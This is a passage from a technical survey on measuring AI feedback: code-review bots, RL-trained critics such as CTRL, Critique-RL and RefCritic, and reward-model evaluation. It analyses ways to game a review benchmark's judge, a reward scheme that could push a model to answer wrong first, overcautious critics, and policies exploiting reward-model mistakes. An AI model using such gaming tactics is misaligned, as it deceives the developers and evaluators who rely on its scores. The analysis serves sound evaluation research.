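The comparisons between AI and people within each of the two GitHub studies are the most reliable, because each study applies the same definition to both. Developers acted on human comments at least three times as often as on AI comments. Human comments were not necessarily three times as likely to be right, because a colleague can insist on a change or refuse to approve the pull request, which a bot usually can't do. Many of the tools in the earlier study also ran on models that are now very old.

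OpenAI's rate is much higher than those of AI tools in open-source projects, but its reviewer is meant to comment only when it is fairly sure. Trębacz and colleagues describe the aim as maximising

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P is a probability. A tool built this way stays silent about doubtful problems, which raises its acceptance rate but lowers the number of bugs it finds.

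The same team compared pull requests written by people with those written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code after 53% of comments on the human-written pull requests and 46% of comments on the Codex-written ones. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on AI-written code. But the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. A fault that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it doesn't affect these rates. OpenAI would need to test the reviewer on code with known faults to find out how many it misses.

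Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The share they acted on could be lower than 99%, because an engineer can ignore a finding without marking it. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool. This figure doesn't measure what developers did with the comments.

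After Beko introduced the bot, pull requests took an average of 8 hours 20 minutes to close, up from 5 hours 52 minutes, though in one project the time roughly halved. Other things may have changed during the same period, and a slower review can be worth it if it catches more bugs. But a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that a tool saves time.

### Ways to game developer behaviour

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues argue that their benchmark is hard to game because a vendor would have to change how thousands of developers behave. They still list five ways to try, along with their defences:

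| Route | Main defence |
|---|---|
| Deploy the tool mostly where developers accept almost everything | Limit of 50 pull requests per author and project |
| Write suggestions that the judge will easily match to a fix | Checks with other judge models and with experts |
| Make many trivial suggestions | Lower precision when developers ignore them |
| Set up projects that use a rival's tool and ignore its advice | The same limit, plus an optional filter for team projects |
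| Improve the tool only while measurement is under way | Continuous measurement |

Requiring several contributors would be the strongest defence against a vendor using friendly or fake projects, but the default leaderboard doesn't apply that filter. The defence against trivial suggestions works only if developers ignore them. A developer with a coding agent can quickly accept ten small changes, and each would raise the tool's precision.

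The judge may be the easiest part of the scoring to exploit. Its instructions accept a partial overlap between a suggestion and a fix, so a broad comment is more likely to match something than a narrow one. Three models from different companies agreed closely on the matches, but this shows only that they apply the instructions in similar ways, and all three might wrongly accept a comment written to exploit those instructions.

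The benchmark also has commercial ties, which the researchers disclose. Most of them work at Martian, which funds and maintains it. One works at Greptile and another at Augment, which both sell review tools that the benchmark ranks, and the expert-labelled set builds on data those two companies had released. The researchers point out that vendors who publish benchmarks tend to win them. Greptile came second in precision in the latest month but only sixth on F1 in a similar period, and nothing in the results suggests favouritism. The code, the prompts, the expert set and a sample of the developer data are public, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

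### Looking for a known defect

Developers can fix only the problems that somebody notices, so measuring what a reviewer misses requires code with a defect that came to light later. *CR-BENCH* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) obtains such code by working backwards from SWE-bench, where each issue comes with its fix. Version records show which earlier pull request introduced the faulty lines. The benchmark gives the review tool that pull request and tests whether the tool would have caught the bug before the merge.

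The researchers kept a bug only if a model classified it as one a reviewer could detect from the code and it came from a single pull request. This left 584 cases, 174 from the human-checked part of SWE-bench. A judge model sorts each comment into one of three groups: a hit on the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. If a tool writes ten comments, of which one is a hit, five are valid suggestions and four are noise, its usefulness rate is 6/10 and its signal-to-noise ratio is 6/4, or 1.5.

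This method scores the text of the feedback, since nobody revises the code in response. But the reference is a real fault that developers later fixed, so the score doesn't depend on what one reviewer happened to mention.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine review systems on the 174 cases, with three judge models. The best system detected about 33% of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool from Google, had a usefulness rate of 78.0% but detected only 8.1% of the bugs. Gemini ranked third on F1 in CodeReviewBench. If that entry is the same product, developers often act on comments from a tool that missed most of the serious bugs in *CR-Bench-v2*.

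The second version also reversed a finding of the first. In March, asking an agent to look again for bugs it had missed seemed to produce more noise. In November, a similar procedure improved both detection and usefulness for all four models tested. The later experiment is more convincing because it used more models and judges, but the trade-off between detection and noise still depends on the set-up.

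The judges are a further source of uncertainty. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.7% of 60 comments. The experts did not agree with one another much more often, at 48% to 75% for each pair. The three judges usually agreed on which of two systems was better but gave different absolute scores, so the order of the systems is more reliable than the percentages. The cases also come from only 11 Python projects, with 63 cases from Django alone.

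Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, collected faults that had led to actual losses at the video company Kuaishou and traced each one to the change that introduced it. Four earlier review models, which researchers had usually evaluated by word overlap, found at most 2.2% of these faults. The best version of the new system found 42.2%, but 91% of its comments were false alarms. Another version reduced false alarms to 75% of comments but found only 20% of the faults. The better choice depends on how much a missed fault costs the company and how much time its developers can spend on false alarms.

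## Training critics on the results of revision

An outcome score can be used to train a critic as well as rank it. In the usual training loop, a reviser writes a draft, the critic writes several critiques of it, and the reviser rewrites the draft one or more times using each critique. A ground-truth check or a judge scores the revisions. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the critic more likely to write critiques that lead to above-average scores. The reviser itself is normally not trained during this process.

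### From RL4F to CTRL

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. The tasks were planning everyday activities, summarising stories and alphabetising lists of words. For plans and summaries, the reward was the revised text's ROUGE score against a reference, so it still measured shared words, but in the revision instead of the critique.

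GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at first. Revising with feedback from a critic trained only to imitate correct critiques of artificial errors lowered this to 38.9%, apparently because GPT-3's own errors were different. Training the critic on the results of revision raised the figure to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." reached 65.9%, a difference of about two lists in a thousand. On summaries, the trained critic beat the same instruction more clearly, by 52.6 to 50.9 on ROUGE-L.

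Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied the loop to programming, with a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Their method, CTRL, has two steps. A 32-billion-parameter critic first learns to imitate critiques written with the test results in view, and then trains on outcomes without seeing those results. The paper reports fixed and broken programs as shares of all programs. Converted to fix and break rates, the results on a set of competition problems are:

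| Critic | Programs passing after revision | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (drafts) | 7.9% | | |
| Untrained | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After imitation | 8.4% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After outcome training | 11.8% | 5.1% | 11% |

Training the critic by imitation made its verdicts much more accurate but did not change the pass rate. Nearly two-thirds of the later gain in pass rate came from breaking fewer correct programs. The percentages are consistent with a test of 165 problems, so the break rate in each run is based on only about 13 correct drafts.

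The trained critic had mixed results with a different reviser. When GPT-4o revised, CTRL's critic raised the pass rate on these problems from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. On a second set of problems, the pass rate was lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

### The three rewards of Critique-RL

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, compared three rewards for a critic of mathematical solutions. All three use the same two facts, whether the draft was right and whether the revision was:

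| Draft and revision | Final-answer reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

In a pilot on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, none of the three rewards produced a good critic. The final-answer and improvement rewards made the critic overcautious. It encouraged the reviser to leave drafts alone, so the reviser broke fewer right answers but got little better at fixing wrong ones. The correction reward made the critic overaggressive, and the reviser fixed more wrong answers but broke no fewer right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one kind of draft, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

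### Why two of the rewards have the same effect

On average, the improvement reward and the final-answer reward push the critic in exactly the same direction. The improvement reward looks stricter because it penalises a revision that makes a correct answer wrong and gives no reward when a correct answer stays correct.

Let *Q*(*c* | *x*, *y*) be the probability that the critic writes critique *c* about draft *y* of task *x*. Let *S*(*y*) be 1 if the draft is right and 0 if not, and *S*(*y*′) the same for the revision. The improvement reward is *S*(*y*′) − *S*(*y*). Training follows the gradient of the expected reward, written ∇, with respect to the critic's parameters. The subtracted term contributes

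∇ Σ *Q*(*c* | *x*, *y*) *S*(*y*) = *S*(*y*) ∇ Σ *Q*(*c* | *x*, *y*) = *S*(*y*) ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible critiques. Their probabilities always add up to 1, and the draft was finished before the critic wrote a word, so nothing the critic does can change this term. In the table, a good critique of a right draft earns one point more than a harmful one under either reward.

In CTRL, subtracting the same number from the reward of every critique of a draft has no effect on training, because the algorithm compares each critique only with others of the same draft. The critic learns from (*R* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *R* is a critique's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that draft's critiques. The subtraction lowers *R* and *μ* equally and leaves *σ* unchanged. In other algorithms, it can make individual updates more or less noisy but does not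 change their average.

The same is true of the result the reviser would get without a critique, so rewarding the critic for improvement over that result, instead of for the final answer, would teach it nothing more on average.

This argument does not apply to the correction reward, because that reward uses multiplication instead of subtraction. Success on a correct draft counts a fifth as much as success on an incorrect one.

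### When it pays to urge a change

A simple example shows what that fifth does. Suppose that when the critic urges a change, the reviser fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 50% of right ones, and that when the critic endorses a draft, nothing changes. Let *p* be the chance that the draft is wrong. The expected rewards are:

| Reward | Urge a change | Endorse the draft | Urging pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
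| Final-answer | 0.3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* | *p* > 0.625 |
| Correction | 0.3*p* + 0.2 × 0.5(1 − *p*) | 0.2(1 − *p*) | *p* > 0.25 |

The final-answer reward is higher for urging changes than for endorsing the draft when 0.3*p* > 0.5(1 − *p*), which is also when revision raises accuracy. The correction reward is higher for urging changes when 0.3*p* > 0.1(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.4, endorsing every draft leaves 60% of the answers right, and urging changes leaves 42%, yet the correction reward averages 0.18 for urging changes and 0.12 for endorsing.

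A critic that cannot tell right drafts from wrong ones has to treat them all alike, so *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong. The model in the pilot solves about 66% of GSM8K's test problems, which puts *p* near 0.34, between the two thresholds. With the example's fix and break rates, such a critic does best by endorsing every draft under the final-answer reward and urging changes to every draft under the correction reward. Xi and colleagues observed both failures, although the real rates in the pilot may have been quite different from the example's.

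On this reading, leaving drafts alone is the right policy for a critic this poor at identifying which ones are wrong, so the final-answer reward is not at fault for the critic's overcaution. When a critic's verdict is nearly certain, *p* is close to 0 or 1, and all three rewards favour the same action.

When a critic's feedback is rewarded only for improving answers, it is especially important to reward the critic for judging drafts correctly too. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for sarcasm detection and treats feedback that brings no observable improvement as neutral. If that includes feedback that turns a right answer wrong, the critic is never penalized for urging a change. Any incentive to leave right answers alone would then have to come from the method's other reward, which the critic earns by giving high scores to right drafts and low scores to wrong ones.

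### Teaching the verdict first

Critique-RL's remedy is to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the draft agrees with the answer key and 0 otherwise, and no revision takes place. In the second, it earns the final-answer reward plus a weighted verdict reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. (The paper gives the weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but also reports that the results are not sensitive to it.)

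With Qwen2.5-7B as the base for both critic and reviser, accuracy after revision on three sets of mathematics problems was:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (drafts) | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% | |
| Imitation only | 51.84% | 78.77% | 59.45% | 67.59% |
| CTRL | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% | 71.42% |
| Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% | 85.20% |

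Critique-RL leads on all three, though its margin over CTRL on AQuA is only two questions if the test has 254, which would fit the percentages. The first row gives the accuracy of the drafts, so the 12.66-point gain on MATH includes any improvement that a second attempt would have brought without a critique.

Two other comparisons come closer to a control. Xi and colleagues trained the problem-solving model itself with reinforcement learning and took a majority vote over 12 of its answers, which reached 56.75%. They also tried SCoRe, which trains one model to correct itself without a separate critic and reached 56.52%. Critique-RL beat both by less than two points, though its reviser received no further training.

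If the threshold argument is right, the choice of outcome reward should matter little once a critic judges drafts well. Results from a 3-billion-parameter model are consistent with this. Accuracy on MATH was 48.6% with the final-answer reward in the second stage, 48.2% with the improvement reward and 47.7% with the correction reward. Dropping the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage gave 47.3%. The 0.4-point gap between the final-answer and improvement rewards is probably due to chance, because their expected gradients are the same, though the paper suggests that the final-answer reward did best because it matches the test most closely.

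In another test, much of the gain may have had nothing to do with the critiques. The reviser was a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the problems came from TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Accuracy rose from 21.6% to 29.0% with CTRL's critic and to 30.4% with Critique-RL's. But CTRL's critic judged only 21.3% of the drafts correctly, almost exactly what it would have scored by approving every draft. If it did approve nearly all of them, the reviser gained about seven points by trying again after the critic had approved its work. Critique-RL's critic judged 51.1% of the drafts correctly, yet the reviser's accuracy was only 1.4 points higher with it than with CTRL's.

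### How much the revision reward adds

If verdicts matter so much, a developer might train a critic on them alone. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the reward for correct verdicts separately from the reward for successful revisions.

They started with a critic trained by imitation on about 10,000 critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, its verdict accuracy was 80.6%, up from 51.8% for the untrained model, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning, or located an error without explaining how to fix it. The 80.6% may also overstate how well it judges drafts. Only 14.4% of the drafts were right, so if the test used a typical sample of them, rejecting every draft would have scored about 86%.

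RefCritic gives the critic a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. If the critic correctly judges a draft to be wrong, the reviser revises it eight times, and the critic also receives the share of those revisions that are right, multiplied by a weight λ. Averaging over eight revisions makes this score less noisy. If each revision has a 30% chance of being right, the standard deviation is 0.46 for one revision and 0.16 for the average of eight. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) also scores critiques by repeated revision, which improved both the model's critiques and its own answers on MATH-500.

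RefCritic's reward ignores how often false alarms break correct drafts. With the fix rate from the earlier example and λ = 1, rejecting a draft that has probability *p* of being wrong earns an expected reward of 1.3*p*, and approving it earns 1 − *p*, so the critic gets more reward for rejecting when *p* is above 0.43. If false alarms broke half of the correct drafts, rejecting would improve accuracy only when *p* was above 0.625, so a critic trained this way would reject some drafts it should approve.

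For the ablation, the researchers trained a critic on verdicts and then continued under the same settings, either with verdicts alone or with both rewards. Accuracy after revision with Qwen2.5-14B was:

| Critic's training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
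| Or, instead, both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, roughly a fifth of the total gain over imitation. Training on verdicts produced the rest. The test procedure favours training on verdicts because the reviser changes only the drafts that the critic rejects. A critic that judges drafts more accurately sends fewer correct answers to be revised, which raises the score even if its advice is no better.

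When a stronger reasoning model was the critic and reviser, accuracy on the same three tests changed by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points after the second phase with both rewards. That comparison does not control for the extra training, so the one gain is hard to attribute to the revision reward.

### Tasks without an answer key

Dialogue and summaries have no final answer to match, but a judge can still decide whether a revision is better than the draft. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) bases its method, RCO, on such preferences. RCO collects four critiques of each draft and five revisions for each critique. A judge model compares each revision with the draft twice, swapping the order. A critique's utility, *u*, is the share of its ten comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting as half a win.

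Training is meant to multiply the probability of each critique by a factor proportional to e^(*u*/β), where β controls how far the critic may move from its starting point. If β were 0.2, the probability of a critique with a utility of 0.8 would rise about sevenfold relative to that of a critique with a utility of 0.4. Adding a constant to all the utilities for a draft doesn't change these probabilities either.

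The rival method used the same judge in the traditional way. The judge read pairs of critiques and chose the better one, and the critic learned to write more like the winners. The results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic allow a direct look at uplift, because the revisers also worked without a critique:

| Source of the critique | Revision preferred to draft | MATH | GSM8K | MBPP (programming) |
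|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 72.6% | 22.9% | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8% | 25.4% | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on judged critiques | 72.9% | 21.9% | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| Critic trained on revisions (RCO) | 84.3% | 32.3% | 71.0% | 41.1% |

The first column of figures counts a tie as half a win. On that measure, the critic trained on judged critiques has an uplift of 0.3 points, and RCO's critic has 11.7. RCO's critic also does better on accuracy and test results, which is reassuring because a judge model supplied the training reward. However, a critic that wrote out the answer would also raise these scores.

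The two critics differed in how they were trained as well as in what the judge looked at. RCO learned from a graded utility, while its rival learned only which critique had won. RCO kept a clear lead even with two critiques per draft and one revision for each, so the number of comparisons does not fully explain its lead. But when Kim and colleagues varied only the reward in their TAIScore experiment, the outcome-only critic beat the critique-only critic by much less. Some of RCO's large margin may therefore come from its training method.

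People then compared RCO's critiques and the resulting revisions with those of three other critics, on 200 drafts. The remaining judgements were ties:

| Compared with | Better critique: RCO / other | Better revision: RCO / other |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B critic | 48% / 17% | 49% / 26.5% |
| 8B critic trained on judged critiques | 38% / 29.5% | 47.5% / 27% |
| Untrained 70B critic | 66% / 15.5% | 43% / 23.5% |

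RCO's lead in critique quality ranges from 8.5 to 50.5 points, depending on the critic it is compared with, but its lead in revision quality is about 20 points against every critic. One of the other critics was trained on judged critiques. People liked its critiques nearly as much as RCO's, but the revisions based on them trailed RCO's by as much as the other critics' revisions did. Its critiques tended to be thorough but vague about what to change. On dialogue tasks, however, people preferred both its critiques and its revisions to RCO's.

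Developers can also use revisions to check a text score instead of replacing it. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, had GPT-4 identify the better of two critiques and then tested its choice. Four small models each revised the draft eight times with each critique. The pair stayed in the training data only if the preferred critique led to a higher average score, from a reward model or, in mathematics, from an answer key. They tested the resulting critics on CRITICEVAL, the benchmark that the same team had built:

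| Critic's training | GPT-4's grade for critiques | Corrected answers in mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.71 | 19.33% |
| Plus unfiltered pairs | 4.84 | 18.79% |
| Plus filtered pairs | 6.07 | 19.26% |

Without the filter, further training made the critiques worse. Although the filter selects for good revisions, it mainly improved the text score. The number of corrected answers never rose above the level reached by imitation. On open-ended tasks, where GPT-4 also graded the revisions, filtered training did raise their average grade, from 5.78 to 6.33.

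Jin and colleagues train a strong model on a weaker model's critiques. They use a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.

### Corrections and capitulations

The reviser can also learn when to resist criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained models to answer a multiple-choice science question, read a stock message that challenged, queried or supported the answer, and answer again. The messages contained no scientific facts, so any correction had to come from the model's own second look. The reward depends on both answers:

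| First answer | Second answer | What happened | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1 |
| Right | Right | Held firm | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Still wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Capitulation | −1 |

The paper adds the parts of the method one at a time, and reports averages over three benchmarks in chemistry, biology and earth science. For Qwen3.5-9B, converting its figures to fix and break rates gives approximately:

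| Added at each step | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.3% | 5% | 6% | 45.4% |
| Final-answer reward | 44.9% | 7% | 8% | 45.0% |
| Reward for both answers | 45.9% | 14% | 7% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights | 46.1% | 13% | 5% | 51.2% |
| Emphasis on the second answer | 46.6% | 15% | 4% | 53.0% |
| A second model to settle the final answer | 46.6% | 25% | 10% | 55.6% |

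With the final-answer reward, corrections and capitulations both increased and cancelled out. Rewarding the change instead brought a clear improvement of five points, but it is not obvious why. For a given first answer, all that matters is how much more a right second answer earns than a wrong one. With the weights above, that difference is 1.1 after a wrong first answer and 1.6 after a right one. The new reward is therefore a final-answer reward with some extra weight on keeping right answers, which hardly seems enough to explain the improvement.

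Xu and colleagues point out that their rewards vary more among attempts at the same question, so the model learns more from each batch. But some of that variation only reflects whether the first answer was right, which the second answer can't change.

The weights could also encourage a model to get its first answer wrong if training adjusted its first answers too, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a higher reward than two right answers. Emphasising the second answer limits this risk. The 9B model's first answers did not get worse, but a smaller 4B model's first-answer scores fell by about one point on average.

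In the last step, a separate model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses an answer. This step raised the fix rate from 15% to 25% but more than doubled the break rate. Because the separate model works on the question again, the final 2.6 points may come as much from another attempt as from a better response to criticism.

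## Judging reward models by the models they train

A reward model produces feedback mainly for a training algorithm. The direct way to test it is to train a policy on its scores and see how well the policy does. Most benchmarks instead check whether the reward model ranks answers as people do, which takes less compute. A reward model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

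The usual test of a reward model uses pairs of answers to the same question, in which people or a checking program have marked one answer as better. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher.

Many scalar reward models learn from such pairs too. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that answer *y*₁ is better than *y*₂ depends on their rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂:

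P(*y*₁ better than *y*₂) = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A 1-point lead in reward gives an answer a 73% probability of being preferred over the other, and a 3-point lead gives it 95%. Both leads count the same toward accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher.

### Two outcome tests

In best-of-*N* selection, a policy writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Suppose a policy gets the counting problem right in 20% of its attempts. The probability that at least one of 16 independent attempts is right is then 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. A perfect reward model would raise accuracy from 20% to 97%, and one that scored at random would leave it at 20%.

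The other test is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting policy π₀. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far it has moved, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Evaluators then test the trained policy on separate tasks.

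Training a policy is a more demanding test of a reward model than best-of-*N* selection. Selection only picks from answers the original policy would write, while a policy in training can learn to write new kinds of answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Two papers from 2024 compared accuracy with these outcomes. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, by Wen and colleagues, found only a weak positive link. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, by Frick and colleagues, had more success finding benchmark measures that predict outcomes. But as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align*, Frick and colleagues trained their policies on a fixed set of answers, which gave the policies less chance to discover answers that fool the reward model.

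### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues ran both outcome tests in *RewardBench 2* (2025). Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good answer among four, so random scoring would be right 25% of the time.

For the selection test, 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, on seven sets of tasks. Their benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87. The researchers deliberately picked a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less. The benchmark may therefore predict less about selection from a strong policy's answers.

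For the training test, they used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks before training. "Matched" reward models started from the same family of models as the policy and learned from preferences about similar prompts:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Score of trained policy |
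|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched, fair to strong | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three matched, weak | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Five mismatched | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The last two columns cover different tasks, so scores can be compared between rows but not between those columns. The benchmark can identify a very bad reward model, but it can't rank the decent ones. Among the nine better matched models, an advantage of almost 19 points on the benchmark made no visible difference to the policy. The correlation between the two scores is about −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine models.

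The correlation is about 0.7 across all 17 models, but it falls to about 0.2 without the worst reward model, whose policy ended far below its starting point. The weak group included models that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which few developers would need a benchmark to reject.

The mismatched models scored highest on the benchmark but produced worse policies than the nine matched ones. Some of the 17 differ in only one respect, which helps separate the causes. Two reward models built on Tulu scored 60.0 and 58.9 on the benchmark, and their policies reached 59.5 and 60.3. With the same preference data and training settings, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 69.5, but its policy reached only 56.4. Another reward model built on Tulu, with only the preference data changed, scored 65.8, and its policy reached 58.5. Policies therefore scored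 three to four points lower with the different base and one to two points lower with the different data, though each figure comes from one or two reward models.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score also gave the best result in selection, but the policy trained with it gained just 0.4 points. It was therefore good at ranking the untrained policy's answers, so the small gain must have come from how training used its scores or from the new answers the policy learned to write. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

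The experiment used only one policy, so the result doesn't establish that matching itself matters. Training a Llama policy with the same reward models would test this. If matching is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should then do better than the others.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is enough for selection but not for training. A policy learns from differences in reward between the answers it writes. If those differences are tiny, it learns slowly, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

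Take a policy that answers the counting problem with 53 most of the time, and two hypothetical reward models:

| Answer | How often the policy gives it | Reward from A | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, right | 20% | 0.51 | 1 |
| 53, nearly right | 80% | 0.50 | 0 |
| No number at all | Almost never | 0 | 0.5 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one pair wrong, because it ranks an empty answer above 53. In best-of-*N* selection, both return 47 whenever it is among the candidates. In training, B works much better than A at first.

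To see why, let π(*y*) be the probability of answer *y*, and *V* the average reward. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number θ, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. The effect of a logit on the average reward is

∂*V*/∂θ = π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *V*)

For the answer 47, this is 0.2 × (0.51 − 0.502) = 0.0016 with model A and 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 with model B, so the push towards the right answer is a hundred times stronger with B. The squares of these terms, added up over all answers, come to at most Σ π(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *V*)², which is the variance of the reward, because a probability squared is never larger than the probability itself. The whole push is therefore close to zero when the variance is.

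The push might still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. In their idealised setting, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast, as long as it gives a high reward to a single good answer that the policy sometimes writes.

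In the small example, multiplying A's rewards by 100 would solve the problem, as would dividing each reward by the standard deviation of its group, as CTRL's algorithm does. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model separates some answers well but hardly distinguishes those a particular policy writes. This could also happen with a mismatched reward model, but Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance, so this explanation for their result remains untested.

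Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true preferences. Five trained reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. A further model kept ArmoRM's ranking but had much smaller gaps between rewards:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
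|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No own answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The published rank correlations are consistent with a sample of six, so these figures probably come from the six models in the table.

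The result depends heavily on the artificial model in the last row. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers put the other five models in the same order, so neither can predict their ranking better than the other. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly, but not how often developers will come across such a model.

The last column may be more useful in practice. Benchmarks usually test reward models on answers from other models, and by that measure the reward model with no training on the policy's answers is the best of the five. But it was the least accurate on the policy's answers, which are the ones it would have to score. A developer can avoid choosing it by mistake by measuring accuracy on a few hundred of the policy's own answers.

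Even training directly on the true reward, which in this experiment was ArmoRM's scores, was slower at first than training on one of the less accurate models. With longer training, the policies that learned from less accurate models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, an effect known as overoptimisation. High variance therefore speeds up learning but doesn't ensure that the policy learns the right thing. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise with them. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy.

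### Right choices for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model explains its choices, so evaluators can check its reasoning as well. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model compares a kind answer with a clinical one. It correctly chooses the kind answer, but only because that answer has a bulleted list.

The policy is trained only on the reward model's choices, not its reasoning. It receives +1 if the reward model chooses its answer over a fixed comparison answer, and −1 otherwise. Bad reasoning does harm by leading to wrong choices later in training. For example, once the policy has learned to add bulleted lists to unkind answers, a reward model that favors lists will choose those answers too.

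Lai and colleagues call a right choice with unsound reasoning "spurious correctness". Their fidelity score counts only choices that are right and soundly argued:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of right choices with unsound reasoning)

They check the reward model's reasoning against a reference explanation written by the language model Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with comments, Gemini merges three reviewers' comments into one explanation. For two other benchmarks, it is given only which answer is better and infers why. Gemini also judges whether the reward model's reasoning covers the decisive points of the reference. On 53 examples, its judgments agreed well with people's (an F1 of 0.90).

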